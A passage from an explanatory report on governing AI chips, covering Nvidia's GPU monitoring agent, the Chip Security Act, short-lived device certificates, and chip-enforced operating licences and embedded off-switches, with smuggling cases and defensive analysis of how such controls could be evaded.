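### If the holder removes the agent

Nvidia's monitoring software cannot disable a GPU or change its behaviour, according to Jacobs in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. A cloud company that uninstalls the software agent loses its dashboard, but its chips keep working. Jacobs, writing when the tool was purely optional, judged it unlikely to stop smuggling because operators could decline to take part.

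The new requirement gives a cloud company that wants more chips from NVIDIA a reason to keep the agent. If the company removes it, it breaks NVIDIA's terms and may lose its place in the queue. Someone who has bought 2,000 stolen GPUs and expects nothing further from NVIDIA has no such reason.

Missing reports are also ambiguous. A cloud company whose chips stop reporting may have sold them, shut down the servers for repairs, or lost its internet connection. NVIDIA has to ask the company and, if the answer is unconvincing, visit the site, where the company may limit what it can inspect. According to Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs*, NVIDIA suspended shipments to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer, after discovering that it was not permitted to open certain boxes at one site. The suspension affected future deliveries but did not establish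 what was in the boxes. Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing.

Many diverted chips may never report at all. If a shell company relabels them and ships them on to China before they reach a data centre, nobody installs the agent, so NVIDIA receives no reports and cannot notice them stopping. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate in December 2026 that the company sells to computer makers and has very little visibility once the finished systems move down the supply chain. To find these chips, NVIDIA would need a list of every GPU it has made and a date by which each should first report.

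Fleet Intelligence also creates new targets for attackers. Someone who broke into NVIDIA's cloud service could learn where customers keep their GPUs, how busy those GPUs are and perhaps when a large training run is under way. An attacker who took over the agent's distribution could do more damage by replacing the read-only agent with a malicious program on every server that accepted the update. Customers who inspect the published source code and install only versions that match it would have some protection.

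### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would legally require chip tracking. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a companion bill in the House. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critical post by a blogger without legal training, quotes the revised version's main provisions.

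The bill requires a "chip security mechanism", which may be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. The options include periodic audits or inventories at the customer's approved site, and location checks based on signal delay. Companies could also give sworn statements, according to Infobae, which relays an article in MIT Technology Review. The Commerce Department decides which mechanism a chip needs, and one may be enough. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, "to the maximum extent practicable" and with techniques feasible when the law takes effect. Fleet Intelligence could therefore qualify if the department found it reliable enough.

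The duty applies to chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. Under that wording, 10,000 accelerators already running in Kuala Lumpur would not need a mechanism until someone moved or resold them.

Most of the deadlines have grown longer since 2025. The last column assumes the bill becomes law in December 2026 with the March text unchanged.

| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version | Latest date |
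|---|---|---|---|
| Require a mechanism on exported chips | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Issue the rule on reporting | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Assess stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | December 2028 |
| Require stronger mechanisms, if appropriate | Mandatory | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment | December 2030 |

The reporting duty covers more than known smuggling. It requires a report to the Commerce Department's export control bureau whenever a mechanism fails to confirm, after a reasonable time for checks or repairs, that a chip has not been diverted. It also covers evidence of tampering, including attempts to disable or deceive the mechanism. If the cloud company removed a required agent from 2,000 accelerators, the government should therefore receive a report even though nobody could say where the chips were. The Standard describes the duty as falling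 on chipmakers, which would then depend on their customers' software to know when they had something to report.

Rehman's strongest objection is that the bill's "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, so a chip holder with enough warning could move incriminating equipment before inspectors arrive. Rehman also notes that the bill allows but does not require the Commerce Department to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user. Without such a record, investigators would find it harder to notice one data centre claiming another's chips as its own.

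#### Kill switches and geofencing

The bill is meant to locate chips and does not give the government a way to shut them down. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found that the 2025 draft contained no language suggesting a mandatory kill switch and banned features that weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process. Because geofencing disables a chip outside an approved area, the ban should cover it unless the law provided a fair procedure first. The draft postponed more invasive measures, such as slowing chips down, until after a feasibility study, but they could return through the later assessment of stronger mechanisms.

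Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's co-sponsors, plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require chips to have operating licences, according to Infobae.

#### The defence bill

The Chip Security Act cleared its last committee obstacle on 3 December 2026, when Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. Eastland reports that the text had changed very little, but Congress had not yet released it. The White House often seeks final changes at this stage, and last year it backed NVIDIA's successful lobbying to remove a different chip measure from the defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the act is likely to become law if it stays in the bill.

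### The dispute over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill from the start. In July 2025, it and other industry groups wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, saying that the tracking requirements were "burdensome" and could fail to achieve their goals. They asked for a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation. In March 2026, the association objected that the requirements were new, untested and possibly unworkable.

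Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, says NVIDIA was more confident in private. He told MIT Technology Review that the company's representatives readily agreed they could do it when he discussed the technical details with them. He added that they never put this in writing, and that he had not asked why NVIDIA did not adopt tracking voluntarily. NVIDIA did not confirm his account, and he has an interest in the bill as a co-sponsor. But the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, quotes NVIDIA as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop".

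The group also argues that the industry can hardly demand worldwide validation of the technology before the law takes effect while opposing the deployment that testing on that scale would require.

Opponents of the original 180-day deadline pointed out that major changes to a chip's design take two or three years. Supporters replied that no redesign was necessary, because the identity key was already in the chip. IAPS estimated that an update could take as little as six months and cost less than $1 million.

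NVIDIA's own announcement has since made it hard to claim that location checks are outright infeasible, because a company that can require foreign customers to prove their chips' locations to auditors probably has a workable method. The objection that the technology is untested still has some force, because Fleet Intelligence runs on machines whose owners agreed to install it. Its use there does not show how a location check would perform against a state trying to extract the keys.

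Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared the options in September 2026 and found checks based on signal delay the cheapest, MIT Technology Review reported. A landmark server can check many chips a day, whereas an inspector has to travel to each site. The magazine also considered delay-based checks the hardest to evade. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an introduction to the CSET report, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

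Smugglers can also deceive inspectors. In a case filed in March 2026, US prosecutors allege that some did so with replica servers, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). Prosecutors say an intermediary bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, and that some $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in 2025. A replica without genuine GPUs could not sign a reply to a landmark server, but a computer with copied keys could. An inspector can notice such a computer where a rack of GPUs ought to be, so visits at short notice would make the signal check harder to cheat.

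## Certificate expiry and renewal

To revoke a certificate, the issuer must learn that something is wrong and then notify every verifier. If 2,000 accelerators disappear and nobody reports them missing, their certificates stay valid. Expiry requires neither step, because the issuer sets an end date when signing the certificate, and verifiers reject it after that date without further notice. An authority that issued only short-lived certificates could cut off missing chips by declining to renew their certificates, and whoever held the chips could not prevent this by blocking messages.

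NVIDIA's verifier reports expiry and revocation separately. For each certificate chain, its documented output includes an expiration date and a status of valid, expired, revoked or invalid. The GPU plays no part in this check, so the result depends on the verifier's clock. An attacker who can change that clock can set it back to make an expired certificate pass, or forward to make a valid one fail.

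### Factory identities and operating credentials

The IEEE 802.1AR standard defines two kinds of device certificate. The manufacturer installs an Initial Device Identifier (IDevID) in the factory to prove where the device came from. A Locally Significant Device Identifier (LDevID), which the owner can usually replace, identifies the device in a particular setting, such as the owner's network.

According to the OPC Foundation's *Device Identity*, a specification for industrial equipment, the standard recommends that an IDevID expire on 31 December 9999, which in practice means never. The specification allows devices to use long-lived certificates only to prove their identity when they first join a network. For daily operation they need other credentials, which can have much shorter lives. An operating certificate that an authority renewed every month would be an LDevID, though LDevIDs are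 not necessarily short-lived.

Factory certificates last so long because they are hard to replace. According to NVIDIA, its ConnectX-9 network adapter keeps its factory certificate in write-protected memory. Cisco (2021) reported that the factory certificates on some of its network products were about to expire and that nobody could change them. Once the certificates expired, Cisco's network controllers would refuse to let the affected devices join, so the company changed the controllers' software to accept a genuine certificate whatever its date. A manufacturer in this position has to either cut off honest customers or ignore the expiry date and lose expiry as a means of control.

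A certificate that never expires can still fail if a certificate above it in the chain expires. The OPC Foundation warns that verifiers then can't fully check the device, and asks manufacturers to plan for the device's whole expected life. As one remedy in its specification, an authority whose own certificate is still valid can add a new signature to a signed record describing the device, without changing the device itself.

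NVIDIA could probably repair part of a GPU's chain in a similar way, because a driver update could replace the three certificates that Gu and colleagues found in the H100's driver.

### How long the certificates last

The periods in the table come mostly from NVIDIA's documentation. One comes from *NVIDIA endorsement distribution API*, a technical examination of NVIDIA's reference-value service on the wiki of the IETF, an internet standards body. Another, included for comparison, comes from Google Cloud's *Compliance für den Zugriff auf interne Netzwerke verwalten*, which covers a network switch in one of Google's data-centre appliances.

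| Certificate or signed answer | How long it lasts | Who replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates that ConnectX-9 makes when it starts | Until the next restart | The device |
| NVIDIA's answer to a revocation query | 1 day | NVIDIA |
| Google Cloud switch certificate | 3 months | The customer's administrator, by hand |
| Sample authority certificate on an NVLink switch, which connects GPUs (NVIDIA) | 1 year | The operator |
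| Certificate for signing revocation answers about the H100 family (NVIDIA) | 3 years, to 31 October 2026 | NVIDIA |
| Certificate for signing ConnectX-7 reference values | 15 years, to the end of 2039 | NVIDIA |

NVIDIA does not appear to have published the most important figure, the lifetime of a GPU's own identity certificate. The chip's holder can still learn when it expires, because the attestation verdict includes the expiration date of the GPU's certificate chain. If NVIDIA follows the usual practice for factory identities, the certificate will last for many years, perhaps longer than the chip's useful life. That would be too long for an authority to wait, so it would need a separate, short-lived certificate.

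Such a certificate would be fairly easy to add. ConnectX-9, like BlueField-3, has spare slots for one. A GPU would not need a spare slot, because certificates are public and the server could store one for it.

Frequent renewal is already normal for website certificates. Those issued since March 2026 can last at most 200 days, and the limit will fall to 47 days by March 2029, according to the security blog Unmitigated Risk. Software makes this practical by automating renewal. Microsoft says its Azure Operator Nexus platform renews internal certificates automatically before they expire, even at sites with no outside connection. But no outside authority can refuse renewal to a site that can renew its own certificates while disconnected.

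### What stops when a certificate lapses

An expired certificate can have three different effects on a device:

- Other parties refuse to deal with the device, though it still works.
- The device loses its connection to the system that manages it, and may carry on with its last instructions.
- The device itself refuses to start.

If an H100's certificate expired, the chip would still work, but other parties would refuse to deal with it, as they would after a revocation.

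Management certificates affect the cluster's operator more directly. On the Google Cloud appliance, if the administrator misses the three-month deadline, software upgrades and attempts to change the network's secrets fail. But operators largely issue these certificates themselves, and a regulator could not withhold renewal from those who do. NVIDIA's *Certificates Management* explains that the company's switches generate a certificate when they first start, and recommends that operators replace it with their own.

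A determined holder can do without other people's trust and run the cluster by hand, so an expired certificate would stop them only if the device refused to start. Published descriptions of NVIDIA's startup check mention signatures but no dates. To enforce an end date, a chip would need a trustworthy way to tell the time, or some other limit on use that its holder could not reset.

### A 30-day certificate

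Suppose the maker of the 10,000 accelerators, acting for a regulator, gives each chip an operating certificate that lasts 30 days. Tenants and model owners agree to reject chips without one. When 10 days remain, a program on the server renews the certificate:

1. The chip generates a new key pair and signs the new public key with its factory identity key.
2. The program sends this request to the maker's renewal service.
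3. The service checks the chip's factory certificate and looks for the chip on a list of those it should refuse.
4. If the chip is not on the list, the service signs a certificate for the new key that lasts another 30 days.

Each chip therefore renews every 20 days. If the renewals are spread evenly, 10,000 chips need 500 renewals a day (10,000 ÷ 20), or about one every three minutes, which is a light load for a single server.

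Now the maker learns that 2,000 of the chips are missing and puts them on the list. A missing chip that was about to renew has 10 days left on its certificate, and one that has just renewed has 30, so no certificates expire in the first 10 days. After that, about 100 expire each day until the last ones expire on day 30. The maker could also revoke the certificates, which would take effect sooner with verifiers that check for revocation.

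An outage of the renewal service harms nobody if it lasts less than 10 days, because every chip has at least 10 days left on its certificate when the outage begins. If the outage lasts 15 days, 500 certificates expire each day from day 10 onwards, and by the end 2,500 chips held by honest owners have no valid certificate. The service also has a backlog of 7,500 renewals. If it clears them all in one day, those chips will all be due for renewal on the same day 20 days later, so it should give the new certificates slightly different end dates.

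#### Speed against tolerance

The same calculation works for any lifetime. If a certificate lasts L days, the chip renews it when R days remain, and there are N chips:

- refusing renewal takes effect in R to L days;
- the longest harmless outage is R days;
- the service handles N ÷ (L − R) renewals a day.

| Lifetime | Time left at renewal | Refusal takes effect in | Longest harmless outage | Renewals a day for 10,000 chips |
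|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 30 days | 30 to 365 days | 30 days | 30 |
| 30 days | 10 days | 10 to 30 days | 10 days | 500 |
| 7 days | 2 days | 2 to 7 days | 2 days | 2,000 |
| 1 day | 8 hours | 8 to 24 hours | 8 hours | 15,000 |
| 1 hour | 20 minutes | 20 to 60 minutes | 20 minutes | 360,000 |

The longest outage the service can have without harm is always shorter than the time the authority may have to wait for the last chip's certificate to expire. Renewing earlier narrows the gap. If 10,000 chips with 30-day certificates renewed every day, the service could be down for 29 days without harm, but it would have to process 10,000 renewals a day, and a refusal to renew would take 29 to 30 days to affect any chip.

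A 30-day certificate lifetime could be short enough for an investigator tracing smuggled chips. Halting chips within an hour in an emergency would require the lifetime in the last row of the table, at which a 20-minute outage starts to cut off honest customers. Very short lifetimes can cause trouble even without an outage. Intel warns that if NVIDIA's verification service is slow, the random number for a GPU check may expire before the check finishes, and recommends that customers' software retry.

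#### What an attacker could do

With 30-day certificates, an attacker trying to cut off honest customers by taking down the renewal service would have to keep it down for more than 10 days, which leaves the maker time to set up a replacement. With one-hour certificates, a brief attack would be enough. The 30-day certificates would also give honest customers some warning if an intruder secretly added them to the refusal list, because their servers would report a refused renewal 10 days before the certificate ran out.

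Theft of the key that signs renewals would be more serious, because the thief could issue valid certificates to the 2,000 missing chips or to devices that do not exist. The maker would then have to revoke its signing certificate and issue new certificates to all the legitimate chips, which would strain a service built to issue 500 a day.

Short certificate lifetimes reduce the damage from the theft of one chip's operating key. The thief can use the key for at most 30 days, provided renewal also requires the chip's factory identity key. A smuggler who has extracted the factory key can keep renewing the certificate until the maker puts that chip on its blocklist. The maker might notice the copy if it and the real chip both requested renewals.

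### Three accidental tests

No government has tried to control AI chips by letting their certificates expire. But companies have let certificates expire on other devices, or had to replace them in a hurry, and their experience gives some idea of what would happen.

#### Chromecasts, 2025

A Chromecast plays video or music from a phone on a television or speaker. Before connecting, the phone checks the Chromecast's certificate so that Google's apps work only with genuine devices, according to the blog mensfeld.pl. This check relies on a chain of certificates, and one in the middle of the chain expired on 9 March 2025. Cyber Security News reports that it had been valid since 12 March 2015, and Bitdefender's *Chromecast chaos* suggests that nobody at Google had renewed it in that time.

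Second-generation Chromecasts and Chromecast Audio devices stopped working with Google's apps. They still worked with unofficial apps such as the media player VLC, according to Slashdot's *As Chromecast Outage Drags On, Fix Could Be Days To Weeks Away*. Google's apps had failed closed, but the devices were unaffected. Lapsed certificates on AI chips would probably have much the same effect.

Google did not give the number of devices affected. Users on its support forum guessed at millions, without much evidence.

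The repair depended on whether the owner had reset the device. Google (2025) warned users not to factory-reset their devices, a common first response to a fault. On 13 March it began sending new firmware to devices that were still connected, and on 17 March it said the problem was fixed for those devices. Owners who had reset their devices could not set them up again without a new version of the Google Home app, which did not reach all users until 20 March.

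Tom Hebb, a former Meta engineer, had suggested that a fix could take more than a month to prepare. Google was faster, apparently because its devices could still receive firmware after the certificate expired. If the update system had relied on the same certificate, the devices could not have received the fix.

#### Cisco routers, 2023

Cisco's vEdge routers connect a company's offices and take instructions from central controllers. At 6:57 UTC on 9 May 2023, a root certificate expired on five models. A router's own certificate could still be valid for years (until January 2038 in Cisco's example), but the chain linking it to the root was no longer valid, so the controllers refused new connections from the routers.

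The routers kept passing traffic on their last instructions until a timer ran out. Restarted routers could not reconnect, and even changing a router's settings could interrupt its service. Futuriom's *Cisco Viptela Customers Deal with SD-WAN "Time Bomb"* (2023) reported that the problem was said to be widespread among vEdge customers.

This design fails open at first and closed later, which gives administrators time to act. Cisco told customers to update the controllers first. Routers that had not restarted would then reconnect by themselves, though they still needed new software before their next restart. To fix a router that had restarted, an administrator had to reach it over a connection that did not depend on the broken one, set its clock back to a date before the expiry, wait for it to reconnect, correct the clock and install the new software.

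Cisco's repair, in which an administrator set the clock back to rescue a router, also shows the weakness of an end date on equipment that someone else holds. A dishonest holder could do the same to keep using an expired device if it relied on a clock the holder could change. An operator with 1,250 servers might have to repair each one individually after a failure like Cisco's.

After the vEdge failure, Cisco published two more notices in October 2024 about expired device certificates that caused connections to its security services to fail.

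#### Secure Boot, 2026

Secure Boot checks that a PC's startup software has a trusted signature. Almost every PC sold since 2011 has it, and its original certificates began to expire in June 2026. This was the first such expiry since Microsoft introduced the feature, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft just issued a Secure Boot warning for 2026* (2026).

Secure Boot is the closest of the three cases to a chip that checks its own firmware. Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) explains that a PC with only the old certificates starts normally and still installs ordinary Windows updates. Secure Boot therefore fails open. If the PCs had not started, this would have been a much larger disaster than the other two cases.

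A PC with expired certificates stops receiving new protections for its startup software, including fixes for newly found flaws and updates to the list of software it should no longer trust. If someone finds a flaw in an old startup program, the PC will keep accepting that program, and an attacker can exploit the flaw. The PC keeps all its computing power but becomes easier to attack over time. An authority that let AI chips expire in this way would weaken the security of honest data centres, but a smuggler with an isolated cluster might hardly care.

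Microsoft is automatically sending new certificates, issued in 2023, to most PCs. Some PCs also need new firmware, which manufacturers may provide only for models they still support. Windows Latest's *Microsoft reveals how to verify Windows 11's Secure Boot update* (2026) reports that some machines will never receive the automatic update, and its advice is for people with older hardware, Windows 10 or an unsupported installation of Windows 11. Microsoft advises against turning off Secure Boot as a workaround, since that would remove the remaining protections.

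If the PCs had failed closed, every machine that missed the update would have stopped, including those that could never receive it. AI chips that refused to start after an end date would carry the same risk. Their maker would have to keep the renewal service running for as long as honest owners used the hardware, even after it stopped selling or supporting that model.

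## Operating licences enforced by the chip

A chip that requires an operating licence checks for one itself, and stops or slows down sharply when it has no valid licence left. An expired certificate has no such effect, because the GPU never checks it.

In a licensing scheme, the authority sends the chip a signed message proving that it may run, which reverses the roles in attestation, where the chip proves its identity to a server. The chip needs only the authority's public key to check the signature, and a smuggler who takes the chip apart and reads that key can't use it to make new licences. The private key stays with the authority, so an attacker would have to break in there to get it. As with firmware signatures, the chip must store the public key where nobody can replace it.

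Operating licences remove the easiest way to avoid control, which is not to take part. A smuggler who never contacts a licensing authority receives no new licences, so the chips stop working once their existing licences run out.

Researchers often call this scheme "offline licensing". It is still a proposal, and little engineering work has been done on it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) classifies 20 hardware mechanisms and warns that engineers have barely examined the ones that policy proposals rely on.

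### Licence, meter and throttle

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, divide a licensing scheme into three parts:

- a licence, which is a signed message stating how much work the chip may do;
- a meter, which counts the work;
- a throttle, which slows or stops the chip when the allowance runs out.

The meter could measure arithmetic operations, clock cycles, energy, or data moving to memory or between chips. Modern GPUs already track many of these. The choice affects whom the licence restricts. A limit on traffic between chips would hamper training a large model across thousands of accelerators but hardly affect one accelerator working alone. The throttle can also be selective, for example by slowing only memory transfers.

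Intel has already sold a simple form of chip-enforced licence. Under Intel On Demand, customers buy licences that unlock certain functions of a Xeon server processor. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites the scheme as a precedent for licensing computing power. It shows that a processor can check a licence and change what it does as a result. But Intel's licences add features to a processor that works without them, and its customers are companies that Intel can sue. Someone who cheated a governance licence would gain the use of the whole chip rather than one extra feature, and might be a foreign army.

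### CNAS's security module

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposes building a security module, a hardened component, into every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would check that the chip's firmware and software are genuine and up to date. Where the rules require a licence, it would also check that the chip has a current one, issued for that chip alone. If either check failed, the module would stop the chip from operating. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence periodically, much as a software company renews the key to a paid program.

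The check for current firmware would by itself force owners to install each required update or lose the use of the chip. CNAS values this as a way to make owners fix known security flaws. But it would also let whoever decides which version is "current" impose restrictions that owners would otherwise refuse.

CNAS says that current AI chips have some of the necessary components. It estimates that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years for the rest, and that the hardest part is protecting the module from the person who owns the chip. How much protection it needs depends on the attacker, and the report considers three settings:

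- In a "minimally adversarial" setting, attackers spend little and are very anxious not to be caught.
- In a "covertly adversarial" one, they spend heavily but still want to hide what they do.
- In an "openly adversarial" one, they spend heavily and do not care who knows.

A cloud company that hopes to buy more chips from NVIDIA probably belongs in one of the first two categories, and a hostile state with a warehouse of smuggled chips probably belongs in the third. CNAS therefore proposes to introduce the technology in stages. Firmware updates could add an early form of licence to chips going to countries with a high risk of diversion. Later chips would be tamper-evident, so an attempt to open them would leave permanent marks that an inspector could find. Full tamper-proofing would come last and make inspections less necessary. Even then, the authority would need a record of who owns each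 chip.

### An offline licence in firmware

According to Petrie (2024), CNAS's report surveyed several mechanisms without concentrating on the details of any one licensing design. Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* works out those details for the simplest version that a chipmaker could deliver as a firmware update.

The licence is a small file containing the chip's identifier, a licence number and an allowance, which is 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles in Petrie's example. Suppose one of the 10,000 accelerators has the identifier 731 and has already used licences up to number 12.

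1. The cloud company sends the regulator the chip's identifier, with any information the regulator requires about its owner, location and purpose.
2. The regulator approves the request and signs a licence for chip 731, number 13, with an allowance of 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. The cloud company loads the file onto the server.
3. When the chip starts, secure boot checks the firmware, and the firmware then looks for an unused licence. It checks the regulator's signature, compares the identifier with the chip's own, confirms that 13 is higher than 12, and rejects absurd allowances such as a negative number.
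4. The chip permanently records number 13 as used, adds 10<sup>15</sup> to its meter and starts work.
5. The meter counts down with every clock cycle. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it reports an error and does no further calculations until it receives one.

At two billion cycles a second, this licence lasts 500,000 seconds, or a little under six days.

The checks block the obvious ways to cheat. If the cloud company copies the file to chip 732, the identifiers do not match. If it loads number 13 into chip 731 a second time, the number is no longer higher than the last one used. If it raises the allowance to 10<sup>18</sup>, the signature is no longer valid. Even an honest operator has to load licences in order, because loading number 14 before number 13 makes number 13 unusable.

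#### The hardware it needs

The firmware design requires a chip that rejects unsigned firmware, blocks a return to older versions, and has some permanent memory that the owner cannot easily alter. Without the block on older versions, called rollback protection, the owner could reinstall firmware from before licensing began. Petrie concludes from an NVIDIA product brief that the H100 already has all three features.

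The chip may have too little memory to record used licences. Petrie suggests recording them in the chip's fuses, tiny switches that change only once, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds of unused fuses. If each licence uses one fuse, a chip with 100 to spare needs licences that last about 18 days on average to cover five years of use. With 20 spare fuses, each licence has to last about three months, and a refusal to issue a new one could take that long to have any effect. A chip with no suitable memory could instead send the regulator a new request, containing a random number, every time it starts. The operator would then need a prompt answer after every restart.

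#### Restarts and stored licences

The meter resets to zero when the power goes off. An operator who restarts a chip one day into a six-day licence loses the other five days and has to load the next licence. This inconveniences honest operators, but it also hinders thieves, who have to unplug stolen accelerators to move them and so lose any remaining licensed time.

Stolen chips would still run if the thief had also taken a supply of unused licences. The design lets an operator store several licences on a server to avoid interruptions, and 30 of Petrie's example licences would keep a chip running for nearly six months. An operator could also keep using its chips after a regulator stopped issuing licences, for as long as the stock lasted. Petrie proposes that the regulator issue more licences only after receiving a signed report from the chip showing that it has used its old ones.

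Petrie estimated in 2024 that a firmware-only demonstration would take three months to develop and that a more robust version would take six. NVIDIA had already made a harder firmware change in 2021, when it restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its chips. That firmware had to distinguish one kind of work from another, while licensing firmware only has to count. Petrie says that workarounds might be unreliable or very expensive, but does not claim that the result would be fully secure.

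### Compute budgets

A licence that grants a fixed amount of work is a compute budget. How long it lasts depends on how fast the chip works:

lifetime of the licence = operations allowed ÷ operations per second

A chip with a top speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second can perform about 2.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations in 30 days (2,592,000 seconds). A licence for that many operations therefore lasts 30 days at full speed and 60 days at half speed.

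Across 10,000 accelerators, the same licences allow 2.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, more than enough for one very large training run. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10<sup>25</sup> operations as a possible initial ceiling for training a model, which this cluster would reach in less than 12 days. A regulator who wanted to keep the cluster within that ceiling for a month could give each chip 10<sup>21</sup> operations. The operator could still continue the same run the next month or on a second cluster, so whoever decides whether to renew the licences has to add up the work across clusters and months.

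Petrie's firmware counts clock cycles, which pass at much the same rate whether the chip is busy or waiting for data, so the count is closer to a measure of time in use than of work done. Another option is to write an end date into the licence and give the chip a timer that its owner cannot reset. The table compares licences that would each last 30 days on a chip in constant use.

| What the licence limits | If the chip is busy half the time | If the chip is switched off for 60 days |
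|---|---|---|
| Operations | Lasts 60 days | Still valid, if the chip can store its balance securely |
| Clock cycles, in Petrie's firmware | Lasts about 30 days at a steady clock rate | Loses the balance of the licence in use |
| Calendar time, with a trusted timer | Lasts 30 days | Expires |

Counting work avoids the need for a clock, which a smuggler might set back as Cisco's customers did to rescue their routers.

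The drawback is that the authority loses control over timing. Once it stops issuing licences for operations, it knows how much more work the chips can do but not when they will do it. The holder of 10,000 accelerators with full budgets could use 2.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations on its most important work within a month, or save them for a year. Such licences could suit a treaty that limits each side's total computing, but they would not work for an emergency halt unless the budgets were so small that operators needed new ones every few hours.

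### Thousands of switches on one chip

An attacker can bypass licensing firmware by defeating one check. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes building thousands of separate checks into the silicon instead. Each check is a small circuit, called a security block, that controls a simple but essential part of the chip, such as an adder or a switch that sends data left or right.

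A block works like this:

1. When the power comes on, the block's allowance is zero, and the part it controls does not work.
2. The block generates a 128-bit nonce. A controller on the chip collects the nonces from all the blocks, and the chip's owner sends them to the authority.
3. The authority signs a licence for each nonce and sends the licences back.
4. Each block checks its licence against a public key wired permanently into the circuit. If the signature is valid and the nonce matches, the block adds the licensed amount to its allowance.
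5. The allowance falls by one with each operation that the block permits. At zero, the block cuts off its part of the chip again.

The nonce replaces the licence numbers used in the firmware design. An old licence contains an old nonce, so a block rejects it without storing a record of used licences. Petrie puts the chance that a block repeats a nonce from any earlier licence at about 10<sup>-25</sup>.

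Cutting off part of the chip makes its calculations go wrong, so an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks on a chip without damaging the circuits they control, and then repeat this on each further chip. Petrie points out that this reverses the usual position in computer security, where an attacker needs to succeed only once. The aim is to prevent the unauthorised use of more than 10,000 chips. Petrie mainly considers an attack by a secret project with about $1 billion and expert engineers. Defending against a state that attacks the chips openly is a more ambitious goal.

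Having many blocks helps only against attacks that must defeat them one by one. If all the blocks share a design error, an attacker who finds it can defeat them all. Petrie therefore proposes putting several kinds of block on each chip, some using different signature methods and others using no cryptography.

The block without cryptography shares 10,000 secret bits with the authority. Each nonce picks out 50 of these bits, and the licence has to contain them. After about 100 licences, issued over roughly five years, the owner has seen at most 5,000 bits, half the secret. The owner would still not know about 25 of the 50 bits in the next request, leaving 2<sup>25</sup>, or roughly 34 million, possible answers. If the block takes a second to check each answer, trying them all takes about a year.

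#### Cost and practical limits

Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks need fewer than 400 million, which is 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

Issuing the licences would take far more signatures than renewing certificates. At one point Petrie assumes 1,000 blocks per chip and two licences per block each day. The 10,000 accelerators in the example would then need 20 million signatures a day, or more than 200 a second, compared with 500 renewals a day for 30-day certificates. Computers can sign that fast, but the authority could not keep the signing key locked in a vault or have officials approve each use.

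Petrie acknowledges several other difficulties. New chips take years to design and manufacture, and longer to replace the chips already in use. The leading chip designers would have to cooperate. The blocks would complicate the chip's layout, and a fault in them could stop honest customers from using it. Other countries would trust the design only after a detailed investigation of how the maker designed and built the chips and installed their keys.

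### Licences without a network connection

A licence can work in an air-gapped cluster, one with no connection to outside networks, because the chip can check it on its own. The chip stores the public key, keeps its own meter and can detect whether a licence is new. Someone can carry the licence file in on a memory stick. Petrie suggests that, in the simplest version, the operator could email the regulator a list of chip identifiers.

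The chip stops without receiving any message, so a licensing authority does not need to send an "off" signal. Petrie notes that no such signal can reliably reach chips that are in an unknown place, behind shielding and without an internet connection.

Embedded off-switches require more outside contact than licensing firmware. The firmware's identifiers never change, so an operator can send them once and later receive many licences. The off-switches' security blocks produce new nonces for every round, and the operator has to send these out of the building. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes of nonces per chip, or 100 megabytes for 10,000 accelerators. A guard cannot tell random numbers from encrypted data, so the operator of a secret facility may worry that other data is leaving with the nonces.

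After a power cut, chips with licensing firmware can restart on stored licences, but security blocks restart with none, so the whole cluster stays down until the authority has answered their new nonces. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, so that operators have time to restore a broken connection to the authority. If a storm cut both the power and the connection, the security blocks would lose whatever time remained on their licences, and the cluster would have to wait for a satellite link or a courier. Losing the licences is useful after a theft, because the thieves cannot start the chips even once.

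### Firmware and silicon compared

Firmware licensing is easier to deploy than a hardware version because it doesn't require a new chip design. Al Ramiah and colleagues estimate that it could be implemented easily, within about a year, but rate its resistance to tampering as low. They also discuss a much stronger approach, flexHEGs (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), which would seal each chip in a tamper-proof box with a second processor that supervises its work. This would take several years of research. Petrie's 2024 paper proposes starting with firmware and moving to hardware two to four years later, using the same licence files and approval process for both.

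Firmware is weaker because the whole scheme depends on one signature check, one meter and one way of halting the chip, all in one place, and on the maker never signing a faulty version. If a release has a flaw, the maker can fix it and tell owners to install the new version, which also blocks the old one. An honest cloud company will probably install it, but whoever holds 2,000 missing accelerators will keep the faulty version for as long as it lets them avoid the licence check.

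Licence checks built into silicon are harder to attack, but nobody can repair a mistake in them, including a bad choice of public key, once the chip has left the factory. The table lists the main classes of attack on each design.

| What the attacker compromises | Access needed | Effect on licensing firmware | Effect on embedded off-switches |
|---|---|---|---|
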